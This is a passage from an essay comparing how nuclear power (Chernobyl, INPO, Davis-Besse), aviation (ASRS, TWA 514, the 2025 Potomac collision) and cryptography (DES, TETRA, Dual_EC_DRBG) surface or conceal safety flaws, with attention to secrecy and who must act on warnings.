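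At a meeting in Vienna that August, Soviet experts blamed the operators for breaking rules and did not mention the rods' defect. The international advisers found this account plausible. Other analysts then tried to reproduce the surge from the Soviet figures but had trouble making it large or fast enough. They looked for a missing mechanism, and some, apparently first in the West, publicly suggested the rods. Soviet experts acknowledged the effect at another Vienna conference in 1987. This is good evidence for Kantrowitz's idea that outsiders without access to secrets can find what insiders are hiding, although the analysts relied on data from the Soviet delegation and succeeded only after the accident.

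INSAG-7 moved much of the blame from the operators to the reactor's design. It withdrew several accusations, including the claim that a rule had forbidden running the reactor at such low power. It still held that the crew had acted badly, above all by changing the test on the spot. But it called it "reprehensible" that a known defect had gone uncorrected for so long, and it blamed poor exchange of safety information and the lack of a strong, independent regulator. Shteynberg told Nuclear Engineering International that the managers of the design bureau and the Kurchatov Institute refused to give even his official commission the data recorded by the reactor's control devices.

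The reactor's fault is a much clearer example of a cherished error than the X-ray laser. Senior designers had repeatedly called the reactor extremely safe, and correcting the fault meant contradicting them. The designers were able to correct it. Less than six weeks after the explosion, they announced changes that doubled the minimum margin to 30 and stopped operators from pulling most rods all the way out. They later installed an emergency system that worked in 2.5 seconds. Secrecy is only part of the explanation, however, since Shteynberg's commission thought the designers had never calculated how bad the consequences could be.

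### How the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations works

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. An accident at one company's plant could threaten every other company's investment, so each had a strong commercial interest in how well the others ran their reactors. Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, an opinion article that recommends the arrangement to AI companies, reports that public support for nuclear power fell from 69 per cent in 1977 to 46 per cent in 1979.

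Every company that operates a nuclear power plant in the United States belongs to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* counts 27 members and describes an unusual arrangement in which the companies oversee INPO but have also given it enough authority to press any one of them to change. This has a chance of working, though it would normally be a poor idea for companies to fund their own overseer, because the members that would suffer from another member's accident outnumber the one resisting change.

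INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes engineers and managers from other utilities, who are hard to mislead because they do similar jobs. It watches the staff at work, compares what it sees with INPO's standards and grades the plant. INPO then presents the results to the chief executives of its member companies at a private meeting. A chief executive whose plant has done badly must therefore face people who understand the criticism and could lose money if the plant does not improve.

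Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that attendance at this meeting is compulsory. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, told the magazine that he always knew what was happening at his company's two reactors in Michigan but knew less about two of its coal-fired units in Ohio. His remark suggests that the system gets an executive's attention, which D'Angelo's cost figures for the A-12 did not.

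INPO's other main activity addresses the kind of failure that happened at Babcock & Wilcox. Its analysts collect accounts of events at all the plants and interview the working staff involved. The D.C. Circuit's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1991) describes three kinds of report that result. A Significant Event Report explains what happened and why. Some events also get a longer Significant Operating Event Report, which recommends changes in design, construction and operation for the whole industry. Operation and Maintenance Reminders cover smaller problems. When a team next visits a plant, it can check whether the managers acted on the recommendations. A warning like Kelly's would no longer depend on one department at the manufacturer, and a plant that filed such a warning away, as the Soviet plants apparently did, would risk a worse grade.

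The reports also go to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that the utilities own. The insurer takes INPO's grades into account when it sets premiums, so a poor grade costs a utility money as well as embarrassing it. Manufacturers and contractors receive only the reports that concern them. All recipients agree not to pass the reports on without INPO's consent.

Since 1982 the NRC has also received copies of INPO's reports. It licenses the plants, can fine their owners and can order a reactor to shut down, so a company that ignores its peers still has to deal with the government. The two bodies work closely together, and jointly prepared the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). This cooperation makes it easier for the regulator to learn from the industry, but it also means that the main outside reader of INPO's reports is one of its regular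 partners.

After Chernobyl, operators from around the world founded a similar body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators, to exchange experience and review each other's plants. No single regulator backs it, and it depends more on its members' goodwill. The Soviet designers could still have stayed silent after Leningrad under such a scheme, but this would have been harder with foreign engineers visiting the plants and asking about past events.

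### Did the institute make plants safer?

American plants have improved greatly since 1979. They produced less than 60 per cent of their maximum possible output around 1980 and have produced about 90 per cent since the early 2000s. Unplanned shutdowns and events that the regulator classed as significant also became much rarer. Output is only an indirect measure of safety, because a company can raise it by postponing repairs. But unplanned shutdowns put demands on a reactor's emergency systems, so having fewer of them is usually a sign of better safety.

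It is much harder to say how much of this INPO caused. After Three Mile Island, the NRC tightened its rules, utilities retrained their operators and rebuilt control rooms, and the industry gained years of experience with plants that had been new in the 1970s. Some of the worst plants closed, which raised the industry's average, and larger companies later bought many of the others. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from NEI, the industry's trade association, credits the utilities, a strong regulator, INPO and a new style of regulation focused on the largest risks, but does not separate their effects. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), an interview about the institute's plans, the INPO interviewee gives the utilities "the bulk of the credit".

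Researchers cannot compare similar plants inside and outside the institute, because all the American operators joined. The next best test would be whether plants improved faster after a poor grade than their earlier records predicted, but INPO keeps the grades confidential. Its secrecy therefore protects its reputation from this test, whether or not anyone intended that. INPO probably did help, since it repaired a specific and well-documented gap in communication, but outsiders cannot reliably measure how much.

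### The lawsuit over its reports

In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group founded by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, asked the NRC for its copies of INPO's event reports under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request US government records. The NRC refused, citing an exemption for confidential commercial information, and the group sued.

INPO and the NRC argued that publishing the reports would make them less candid. INPO's engineers rely on what plant workers tell them, and the workers often have to criticise themselves or guess at causes. They might say less if they expected to be quoted in a newspaper. The group already had access to the basic facts, because plants must report safety incidents to the NRC separately. It wanted the analysis, which was the part most likely to suffer if workers spoke less freely.

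The courts never established whether they would have stopped. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1990), the trial judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia thought this was impossible to predict. He ruled for the NRC on a different ground, that forced publication would make INPO and the NRC warier of each other and less collaborative. On appeal in 1991, three judges of the D.C. Circuit rejected this reasoning because it would let any company keep its documents confidential by threatening to cooperate less.

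The same judges found no evidence in the record that workers would be less frank if the reports became public. Workers already talked to INPO knowing that their employers and federal regulators would review their comments, and hundreds of people across the industry could read the reports. INPO did not claim that publication would make it stop writing them or write them less carefully. It said only that it would stop giving them to the NRC voluntarily, and the NRC admitted that it could make the plants hand them over. The judges sent the case back for the trial court to examine the effect on candour.

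That examination did not take place. The full D.C. Circuit reheard the appeal and decided it seven to four in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (1992). The majority held that commercial information given voluntarily to the government is confidential if the provider would not normally release it to the public. Environmental Law Reporter's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992) describes this as a categorical rule, meaning a judge need not ask whether publication would do harm in a particular case. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who joined the Supreme Court the next year, wrote the dissent. The Supreme Court declined to review the case in 1993.

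The ruling protected the regulator's valuable supply of information, but it did so by making the provider's usual disclosure practice the test for withholding. Under the 1992 rule, the NRC would have had to meet a stricter standard to withhold reports it had demanded than to withhold the same reports submitted voluntarily, so the way it obtained them could decide what the public saw. In a 2019 case about grocery shops, the Supreme Court removed much of that difference by making it easier to withhold compelled information as well.

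The argument that secrecy encourages candour is weaker for event reports than INPO suggested. Workers who have made a mistake probably fear their employer more than a campaign group, and the employer already gets the report. Aviation's confidential reporting schemes address that fear by concealing who made the report. INPO could also have published its analyses after removing names and plant details, although in such a small industry many readers would have guessed the plant.

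Privacy is easier to defend for the plant grades, which the lawsuit did not concern. If INPO published them, a poor grade could move a company's share price and give its opponents evidence in court. Managers would argue over every sentence, and visiting engineers, whose own plants will be inspected in turn, would be tempted to soften their findings. Privacy helps keep the inspections frank, but people who live near a poorly graded plant bear part of the risk without knowing the grade. They cannot find out what the owner did about it and have to trust that the NRC will act.

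### The corroded reactor head at Davis-Besse

In March 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the plant where the valve had stuck in 1977, found a hole in the steel lid of the reactor. Cooling water, which contains boric acid to help control the reaction, had leaked through a crack in one of the tubes that carry the control rods. The acid had eaten through about six inches of carbon steel, and only a stainless steel lining about a centimetre thick still held back the water. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water quickly and needed its emergency systems to prevent a meltdown.

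The damage had developed over several years. Workers had seen acid deposits on the lid during earlier shutdowns and had not removed them all. Staff also had to replace the filters of radiation monitors in the reactor building far more often than usual because fine rust clogged them. The industry had known since the 1980s that leaking boric acid could corrode carbon steel, and in 2001 the NRC had warned about cracked tubes after other plants found them. Unlike in 1977, the warning had reached the plant's owner, but its managers played down the evidence and kept the plant running.

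INPO's teams visited Davis-Besse during those years. They had the skill and access to connect the deposits with the clogged filters, but their reviews did not lead anyone to find the hole, nor did they change a management that put production ahead of finding the leak. INPO is good at passing lessons between plants, but a plant can accept a lesson on paper while the same fault grows on its own reactor. A visiting team that checks whether procedures exist may miss this unless it also examines the equipment closely or listens to workers who doubt what their managers say.

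The government's inspectors also missed the fault. The NRC wanted the plant to stop for an inspection by the end of 2001, but let it run until mid-February 2002 after the owner objected. Adding a public regulator to private peer review therefore did not guarantee that either would find the fault. Both relied heavily on what the owner told them, and the owner later admitted that its employees had given the NRC false information.

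Outsiders could examine the NRC's failure much more closely than INPO's. The NRC published a long review of its own mistakes, and its inspector general criticised the decision to let the plant keep running. INPO's evaluations of Davis-Besse were private, so the public could not easily tell whether its teams had overlooked the acid, reported it and been ignored, or given the plant a good grade. In November 2004 INPO issued *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture*. The international advisers had coined the term "safety culture" after Chernobyl for the attitudes and habits that make people put safety first.

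## Aviation: confidential reports of near misses

At Davis-Besse, the regulator relied heavily on what the plant's owner told it. In American aviation, pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can bypass their employers and report near misses, events that caused no harm but easily could have, to a government office that hides their names from both their employers and the regulator. The government set up this reporting system after an airliner crashed. About six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had narrowly avoided the same kind of crash.

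### TWA Flight 514

On December 1, 1974, high crosswinds at Washington National Airport forced TWA Flight 514, a Boeing 727, to divert to Dulles. A controller told the crew they were "cleared for the approach" while the aircraft was still 44 miles away. An approach is a published path down to a runway, with a minimum altitude for each segment. The captain took this to mean that nothing was in the way, and the crew immediately descended towards 1,800 feet, a minimum that applied only much closer to the airport. He noticed that the chart showed a minimum of 3,400 feet for a nearby segment, but decided it didn't apply because he was not on that segment. The aircraft hit a Virginia mountainside at about 1,670 feet, killing all 92 people on board.

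The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975) traces the crash to a misunderstanding about who was responsible for keeping the plane clear of the ground. The controller believed the pilots were, while the pilots believed he was. About half an hour earlier, another crew approaching Dulles had asked the controller what altitude was safe, and had landed without trouble.

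In October a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach but landed safely. They realised it only when they reviewed the chart after landing, and reported it to an anonymous safety programme that United had started that January. A United representative spoke to the control tower at Dulles and left believing that controllers would in future wait until a flight was about 30 miles out before clearing it for this approach. United then warned its pilots that "cleared for approach" generally meant they were on their own. It saw no need to recommend anything to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation and runs air traffic control. According to *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model*, nobody told the other airlines.

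The Air Force and TWA itself had both told the FAA that pilots could misread the phrase. FAA witnesses testified after the crash that they had not known it could be misunderstood, but the NTSB found that the evidence contradicted them, and listed the agency's delay in acting as a contributing cause. The reform that followed dealt mainly with the failure to pass a warning between airlines, rather than the FAA's failure to act on the warnings it received.

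### Why pilots would not report to the regulator

Witnesses at the NTSB's hearing said that pilots and controllers kept quiet about unsafe conditions because they feared punishment. In the spring of 1975 the FAA invited reports and promised not to discipline people over incidents they reported within five days. Most aviation organisations opposed the programme.

An earlier FAA scheme for reporting near collisions, which ran from 1968 to 1971, had given people reason to distrust the agency. According to *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980), the FAA withdrew its promise of immunity after about a year, and then received so few reports that it abandoned the scheme. Participants also believed that the FAA had manipulated or left out the data they supplied.

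Linda Connell, a former director of the system that replaced the 1975 programme, says in AOPA's *Safety through confidentiality* that the FAA had received no reports in six months. That may be an exaggeration, since Eisenbraun writes that the number of reports rose about tenfold under the new system, which would mean the old one had received some. Connell recalled that the pilots' union told the FAA it could have a reporting system only if somebody else received the reports.

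The FAA turned to NASA, which could not fine a pilot or suspend a licence and was already studying human error in flying. NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) on April 15, 1976. The FAA helps pay for it, so the system depends partly on an agency whose mistakes its reports may reveal.

### What happens to a report

The top strip of the report form has the sender's name and contact details. Two analysts, typically experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, read each report within five working days. With the sender's name attached, NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA.

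An analyst who needs more detail may telephone the sender. In the early years, analysts wanted to do this for about one report in six. Analysts may not contact anyone else to check the story, according to *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, which Reynard wrote while he was the system's director. An ASRS report is therefore one person's unverified account.

The analyst then removes anything that could identify the people involved, including the airline's name. NASA stamps the strip with the date, posts it back to the sender and keeps no copy. It later destroys the original report and then has no name to reveal if somebody demands one. The FAA states in *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) that NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality.

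If a report describes a fixable hazard, such as a misleading chart or a faulty navigation aid, NASA alerts whoever can fix it. Analysts also choose some reports for fuller study and put them in a public database, where "ZZZ" replaces airport names. According to AOPA, the online reports made up about 7 per cent of the total in 2018. Outsiders can search these reports without learning who wrote them, but INPO never allowed such searches of its reports on nuclear plants.

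### What the immunity covers

The sender gets two kinds of protection. The FAA may not use an ASRS report, or anything derived from it, to punish anyone, unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. The agency may still learn of a violation in some other way, for example from a controller who saw an aircraft leave its assigned altitude. In that case it can investigate and formally find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

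1. The violation was inadvertent.
2. It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
3. The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
4. The pilot can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

The returned strip provides that proof. Controllers have a separate programme with its own terms.

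Until 1979, the second protection was much broader, and a single timely report shielded everybody involved in the incident. Langhorne Bond, then head of the FAA, wanted to abolish this immunity, saying it had blocked 116 enforcement cases against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, when the agency completed 324. He also complained that at least one airline gave its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have broken a rule. Congressman John Burton replied that about 28 per cent of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA did not ask NASA in time whether a report existed. Pilots' and controllers' organisations predicted that people would stop reporting without the immunity. The two sides settled on the narrower terms above.

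The predicted collapse did not happen. *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997) puts the number of reports at about 5,000 a year before the change and about 32,000 a year by 1997. The FAA's earlier scheme had collapsed when it lost its immunity, so who receives the reports may matter more than immunity. The comparison is imperfect, because in 1979 the FAA only narrowed the newer system's immunity. Reynard's experience running the system led him to a similar view, that a scheme could succeed without the waiver of penalties but not without the ban on using reports as evidence. Connell also told AOPA that about 42 per cent of reports did not involve broken rules, so the people who filed them had no penalty to avoid.

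### What the reports have changed

By the end of 2023, NASA had received 2,068,784 reports and issued 7,436 alerts, according to its *ASRS Program Briefing*. The totals have since passed 2.3 million reports and 8,150 alerts, and the system's newsletter, *CALLBACK*, says that more than 10,000 reports now generally arrive each month.

Some of the early alerts concerned the kind of danger that destroyed Flight 514. One night a pilot approaching Las Vegas descended to 3,500 feet, as the controller had offered, and followed the controller's headings. He had to ask at least three times for the minimum safe altitude before learning that it was 4,800 feet. This was the second such report, and NASA told the FAA, which changed its procedures there. At Tucson, a controller directed a pilot flying at 3,500 feet towards a mountain 3,699 feet high. The pilot knew the area and refused. NASA found that this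 incident was also part of a pattern, and the FAA took corrective action.

More recent corrections are often smaller. In 2023 Los Angeles airport agreed to repaint and move a marking that pilots found hard to identify in bad weather, and an FAA office agreed to correct a chart that was inconsistent with another. When mirrors at a solar power plant in the California desert dazzled pilots, NASA issued an alert, and the complaints also reached the state's energy commission. The operator eventually repositioned the mirrors.

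These repairs were real, but the errors were ordinary ones in Kantrowitz's sense, because correcting them cost little and embarrassed nobody powerful. There is less evidence that the system helped with larger problems. In 1979 its own advisory committee, which otherwise praised it warmly, conceded that the system had not yet caused significant changes in how aviation was organised. Bond claimed that the FAA already knew about most of the problems the system identified, but he was hardly neutral, since an ASRS study had just contradicted his agency's projections of near collisions. Reynard thought it reasonable to assert that the system had prevented accidents, but admitted that nobody can document an accident that did not happen.

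NASA now issues far fewer alerts per report. In its first quarter the system received 1,464 reports and sent 130 alerts, about one for every eleven, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*. In 2023 it received 106,087 reports and expected to issue 243 alerts, about one for every 440. This may only mean that more people report the same known hazards. But Connell said the budget had been flat since 1997, while the number of reports roughly tripled. Analysts may therefore also have less time to find the important ones.

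### Why the number of reports is not an accident rate

NASA knows how many reports of a given kind of near miss it receives, but not how many such events happen or what fraction people report. It therefore cannot tell whether a rise in reports means more danger or more willingness to report. If 1,000 events happen in a year and people report a tenth of them, NASA gets 100 reports. If the number of events then halves and people report three tenths of them, NASA gets 150 reports, even though flying has become safer.

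The fraction of mistakes that get reported varies a great deal. In the late 1970s controllers sent 44.5 per cent of the reports. In March 1996 they sent 83 out of 2,568, or about 3 per cent, according to NASA's *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996). *Voluntary Revelations (Expanded Version)* (Rosenkrans, 2012) describes how controllers filed far more reports after they got a reporting programme of their own, so the low share in 1996 does not show that they had almost stopped seeing mistakes.

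AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’* quotes NASA calling the 2023 surge in reports a "positive indication". That may be right, but the surge was measured against 2020, when the pandemic had grounded much of the world's air traffic. NASA received slightly more reports in 2019 than in 2023.

The immunity also affects which events people report, since a pilot who thinks a controller noticed a mistake has more to gain by filing. Analysts then select only some of the reports for the public database. The reports are still useful for identifying hazards and understanding why people encounter them, but investigators need records that don't depend on anyone's decision to report to measure how often a hazard occurs.

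### Pooled airline data

Many airlines routinely download data from their aircraft to look for events such as unstable landings, whether or not the crew reported them. Many also run their own reporting programmes, in which a committee from the airline, the FAA and usually the employees' union reviews each report. These programmes send copies of the reports to ASRS (NASA, 2021).

In 2007 the FAA and the industry began combining these sources in a programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing. MITRE, a non-profit research company, holds the airlines' data and removes identifying details. An airline can compare its record with the average for the others, but cannot look up a particular competitor's record. The FAA sees combined results and has agreed not to use them to punish anyone.

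The FAA's order *Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP)* (2003) protects the information the agency receives through airlines' reporting programmes from public disclosure. The pooled data can show how often a hazard occurs, but passengers and independent researchers cannot search it. They can search ASRS, which has accounts of individual incidents but cannot show how common a hazard is. The airlines would probably share less if rivals, journalists or lawyers could read everything, but the arrangement leaves the FAA as the main reader with the power to change a flight route.

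### The collision near Reagan airport

On the evening of January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet operating as American Airlines Flight 5342 collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 64 people on the jet and the three on the helicopter died. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) calls it the country's deadliest aviation accident since November 2001.

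The FAA had placed a helicopter route close to the airliners' approach path to one of the runways. Controllers kept helicopters and airliners apart largely by visual separation, in which a pilot agrees to watch for another aircraft and stay clear of it. This lets more aircraft use the same airspace, but it fails if the pilot does not see the other aircraft or watches the wrong one. Before the accident, records showed thousands of close encounters between airplanes and helicopters near the airport.

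In its finding of probable cause, reprinted in Flying's *NTSB Issues Recommendations After Fatal D.C. Collision*, the NTSB puts most of the blame on the FAA. It faults the agency for where it put the route, for not regularly reviewing its helicopter routes and the available data, and for not acting on recommendations to reduce the risk of a collision there. It also blames the air traffic system for relying too much on visual separation to keep traffic moving. AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report* lists among the contributing factors a blocked radio transmission to the helicopter, whose crew was also flying above its route's published altitude. These factors help explain why the aircraft met that night, but a few such slips could be fatal because of where the route was.

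More confidential reporting would probably not have prevented this accident. The FAA already had enough data, and it didn't need to know any pilot's name to move a route. Fifty years earlier, before the country had built its very good system for collecting warnings, the NTSB criticised the FAA in much the same way over Flight 514, for failing to act on a problem it had known about for years.

Officials may have had an understandable reason for leaving the route alone. Thousands of encounters had ended without a collision, and a manager could read that record as proof that visual separation worked. Changing the route would have meant restricting either military helicopters or a busy airport, both of which had influential users. The route therefore resembles one of Kantrowitz's cherished errors more than it resembles the faulty charts and markings that ASRS readily corrects, although the findings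 do not show that anyone at the FAA knowingly protected a mistake.

### Collecting warnings and having to act on them

NASA's *Program Outputs* states that ASRS "has no direct operational authority of its own". It can send the FAA an alert but cannot make the agency change a procedure. This separation from power is also why pilots trust NASA. The FAA and others answered 108 of the first 130 alerts, a respectable record for a system that relies on goodwill, but an answer does not mean the problem was fixed.

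Nuclear operators handled this better, at least in principle, because a plant that ignores INPO's warnings risks a worse grade. The FAA faced no comparable pressure over its helicopter routes. It ran the air traffic system, held the data and decided whether the data justified a change.

The NTSB is independent of the FAA, but it can only make recommendations. After the collision it issued 50 to the FAA, the Army and other agencies, according to AIN's *NTSB Probable Cause Cites FAA Lapses in DCA Collision* (2026). Federal law requires the transport secretary to answer the Board's recommendations in writing, although the secretary may reject them. Congress could require a similar written answer to serious patterns in ASRS reports and the pooled data, set a deadline, and make a named official publish the reasons for any refusal. This would take staff time and sometimes produce empty replies.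 But it would keep reporters' names secret, and it could have made the FAA explain before January 2025 why it was keeping a helicopter route so close to a landing path.

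## Cryptography and software: open designs and delayed disclosure of flaws

The FAA could leave a dangerous helicopter route in place because it controlled both the route and the data about it. A cryptographer who doubts a published cipher can attack it without permission, and a successful attack is hard to dismiss. Ciphers are therefore a good test of whether outsiders find errors that insiders miss or protect. Flaws in software already in use are harder to handle, because announcing one before it is fixed also alerts criminals.

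### Kerckhoffs's principle

A cipher has an algorithm, the general method for scrambling a message, and a key, a secret number that sets the method for one user or conversation. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist teaching in Paris, published six principles for military ciphers. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) explains that, under one of these principles, an enemy should be able to steal the system without causing trouble. Only the key has to stay secret. The mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened this to "The enemy knows the system being used."

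A user can replace a leaked key in moments, but a leaked algorithm may have to be replaced in millions of devices. Each of those devices, and each engineer who works on the algorithm, is another chance for it to leak.

Kerckhoffs required designers only to assume, while designing, that the enemy had the plans, not to publish them. Hall and colleagues concede that hiding a well-made system can make it harder to attack, since the attacker first has to work out what it does. They object to relying on secrecy because it creates false confidence and keeps out people who would find faults. The case for publication therefore depends on whether those people look. The security writer Bruce Schneier, whom Hall and colleagues cite, warns that open code is safer only if somebody studies it and the developers repair it promptly.

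Even a perfect cipher is open to brute force, which means trying every key. An n-bit key has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work.

### What the designers of DES kept to themselves

In 1973 the US National Bureau of Standards, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asked for a cipher to protect unclassified government data. According to Kostyuk and Landau's *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG* (2022), the bureau had no cryptographer on its staff, and the NSA did not want its own design techniques to become public. IBM submitted the winning cipher, known as DES. NIST's short history, *Data Encryption Standard*, says the bureau took public comments and held two workshops before adopting it in November 1977. But few outsiders could judge it. Cryptography barely existed as an academic subject at the time, according to *The Legacy of DES* on Schneier on Security.

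The National Bureau of Standards published the whole algorithm but not the reasons for the design of its S-boxes, eight tables that each replace six bits with four. The bureau recorded that participants at one workshop questioned whether a standard should rest on classified criteria. IBM explained that the NSA had learned something sensitive while testing the cipher and had asked the company not to discuss it. Many people suspected a trapdoor, a hidden weakness that would let the NSA read messages.

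The secret was in fact a strength. Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, revealed that IBM's team, of which he was a member, had known by 1974 about a powerful technique called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker gets the target's machine to encrypt two messages that differ in a known way. DES mixes message bits with key bits using an operation written ⊕, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. If a and b are the corresponding parts of the two messages and k is part of the key, then

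(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b.

The unknown key cancels out of the difference between the messages, so the attacker can follow that difference as far as the S-boxes. If an S-box turns one input difference into a particular output difference unusually often, the attacker can chain such tendencies through the cipher's sixteen rounds and eventually deduce the key. IBM's designers therefore required that, of the 32 pairs of inputs with any given difference, no more than eight should produce the same output difference. The attacker's chance of predicting the output difference is then at most one in four at each S-box on the path, and roughly (1/4)ⁿ across n S-boxes. The designers also arranged the wiring so that any path would pass through many S-boxes.

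Outsiders worked this out about sixteen years later. Biham and Shamir (1990), in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, broke an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer. Their attack was also faster than brute force against any version with up to fifteen rounds, but DES itself has sixteen. They later estimated, in a figure Coppersmith quotes, that attacking the full cipher would require the target's own machine to encrypt about 160 trillion messages chosen by the attacker, which is hopeless in practice.

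Coppersmith credits IBM's designers with this hardening, though people often credit the NSA. He says the designers kept the technique quiet after discussions with the NSA because it would work against many other ciphers. He helped design the S-boxes and admitted to strong opinions about them. In its *Unclassified Summary* (1978), the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found only that the NSA had "indirectly assisted" with the S-boxes' structure, so the NSA's share of the credit is uncertain.

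The silence probably helped the NSA read other countries' messages for some years, though nobody outside the agency can say how much. Meanwhile, designers elsewhere built ciphers without knowing about the technique. One was FEAL, from the Japanese telephone company NTT, and academics broke versions of it with early forms of the same technique. The silence also gave users of DES a reason to distrust its S-boxes, which were the soundest part of the cipher.

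The actual weakness of DES was its 56-bit key length, which anyone could see. At a 1976 workshop, officials said a brute-force attack would take 17,000 years on their existing machines. Most participants thought somebody could build a special $10 million to $12 million machine that would do it in six months to ten years. One scientist predicted that by 1990 a $72 million machine could do it in a day.

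The Senate committee reported that the NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key was enough for DES but had not tampered with the design. According to Kostyuk and Landau, an internal NSA history later confirmed that the agency's pressure had forced IBM to accept a 56-bit key instead of the 64-bit key it wanted. The longer key would have been 256 times harder to find by brute force. In 1997 thousands of linked computers found a DES key in 96 days, and the next year a machine that cost $250,000 found one in 56 hours. Most of the scientists the Senate consulted had thought DES would be adequate for five to ten years, and they were right, but by 1998 it had been the standard for more than twenty.

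The public critics were therefore right only about the part of DES they could examine. They also took some risk in speaking out. In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to a society of electrical engineers warning that its members' publications might break export law. The committee found that he had acted on his own, but admitted that the vagueness of the rules was bad for research.

Secrecy did more obvious damage to a new idea. In the early 1970s three mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's code-breaking agency, found ways for two people to communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. GCHQ did not see the potential and did nothing with the work, which stayed classified until 1997. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie, Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman, who later criticised military secrecy, published the same basic idea, which now protects most purchases on the internet. GCHQ's neglect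 of the work strongly supports Kantrowitz's claim that a hierarchy may not listen to an unexpected idea, though the case also shows that secret researchers can have one first.

### The short key in TETRA's secret cipher

TETRA is a European radio standard from the 1990s that police forces, emergency services, ports and power companies use. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), which controls the standard, made most of it public but kept the encryption algorithms secret. Zero Day's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"* explains that only radio manufacturers and others who signed a strict confidentiality agreement could see the algorithms. According to Crypto Museum, the only reviewers were other members of ETSI's expert group.

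Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels (2023) broke this secrecy by extracting the algorithms from an ordinary Motorola radio. In *All cops are broadcasting*, they describe a flaw in TEA1, the cipher ETSI had approved for general use worldwide, which had been in service and secret for more than two decades. TEA1 compresses its 80-bit key to 32 bits. This reduces the number of possible keys from more than a trillion trillion to about 4.3 billion, and a single consumer graphics card could try them all in under a minute.

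One of the developers told Crypto Museum that the short key was necessary to get the cipher approved for export, and that it was clearly visible in the code. Manufacturers who signed the confidentiality agreement could therefore see the weakness but were not allowed to warn their customers. A foreign intelligence service could have found it by stealing the specification or taking a radio apart, and would have had no reason to tell anyone. Other researchers had found the same weakness and did not intend to publish it.

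ETSI (2023) denied that TEA1 contained a "backdoor". It said that export rules determine the strength of such ciphers, that it had written the security standards with national security agencies, and that it knew of no attacks on working networks. *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1*, a later outside analysis, calls the label debatable. What buyers knew matters more than the label. If the 32-bit key had been openly declared, a port buying the radios could have added its own protection, but it had no reason to if it thought the key had 80 bits.

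Meijer and colleagues suspect that secrecy also discouraged researchers from examining the public parts of TETRA. They write that they could have identified one of the two most serious flaws, which affects all the TETRA ciphers they studied, without knowing the secret algorithms.

ETSI first claimed that the research had found "no weaknesses" in TEA2 and TEA3, although the researchers had reported an oddity in TEA3 that they could not explain and had advised against using it until it had been properly studied. ETSI also planned to keep its new generation of ciphers confidential, but in November 2023 it announced that the committee in charge, which includes manufacturers, operators and governments, had agreed unanimously to publish all of the radio ciphers and invite academic review.

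### Dual_EC_DRBG: suspected early, withdrawn late

Publishing a design does not guarantee that anyone will correct it. Keys have to be unpredictable, so computers make them with random-number generators, which stretch a short random input into a long sequence. Dual_EC_DRBG, one of four generators that NIST standardised in June 2006, relied on two published constants, P and Q. A person who chose them together could know a secret number linking them, while the constants would look ordinary to everyone else. After seeing a small amount of the generator's output, that person could use the secret number to predict later output, including keys.

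Kostyuk and Landau describe how the NSA, which had promoted the generator, avoided early scrutiny of it. The agency first took the design to the American National Standards Institute, whose membership fee keeps most universities away, and to an international body that admits only national standards organisations. NIST then adopted much of the work those bodies had done. The process was formally public, but the academics most likely to object joined it late.

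In early 2006 researchers showed that the output of Dual_EC_DRBG was slightly biased, a serious fault in a random-number generator. It was also far slower than its rivals. In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson told a cryptography conference that whoever picked its constants could have built in a back door. Schneier on Security's *The Strange Story of Dual_EC_DRBG* brought the warning to a wider audience.

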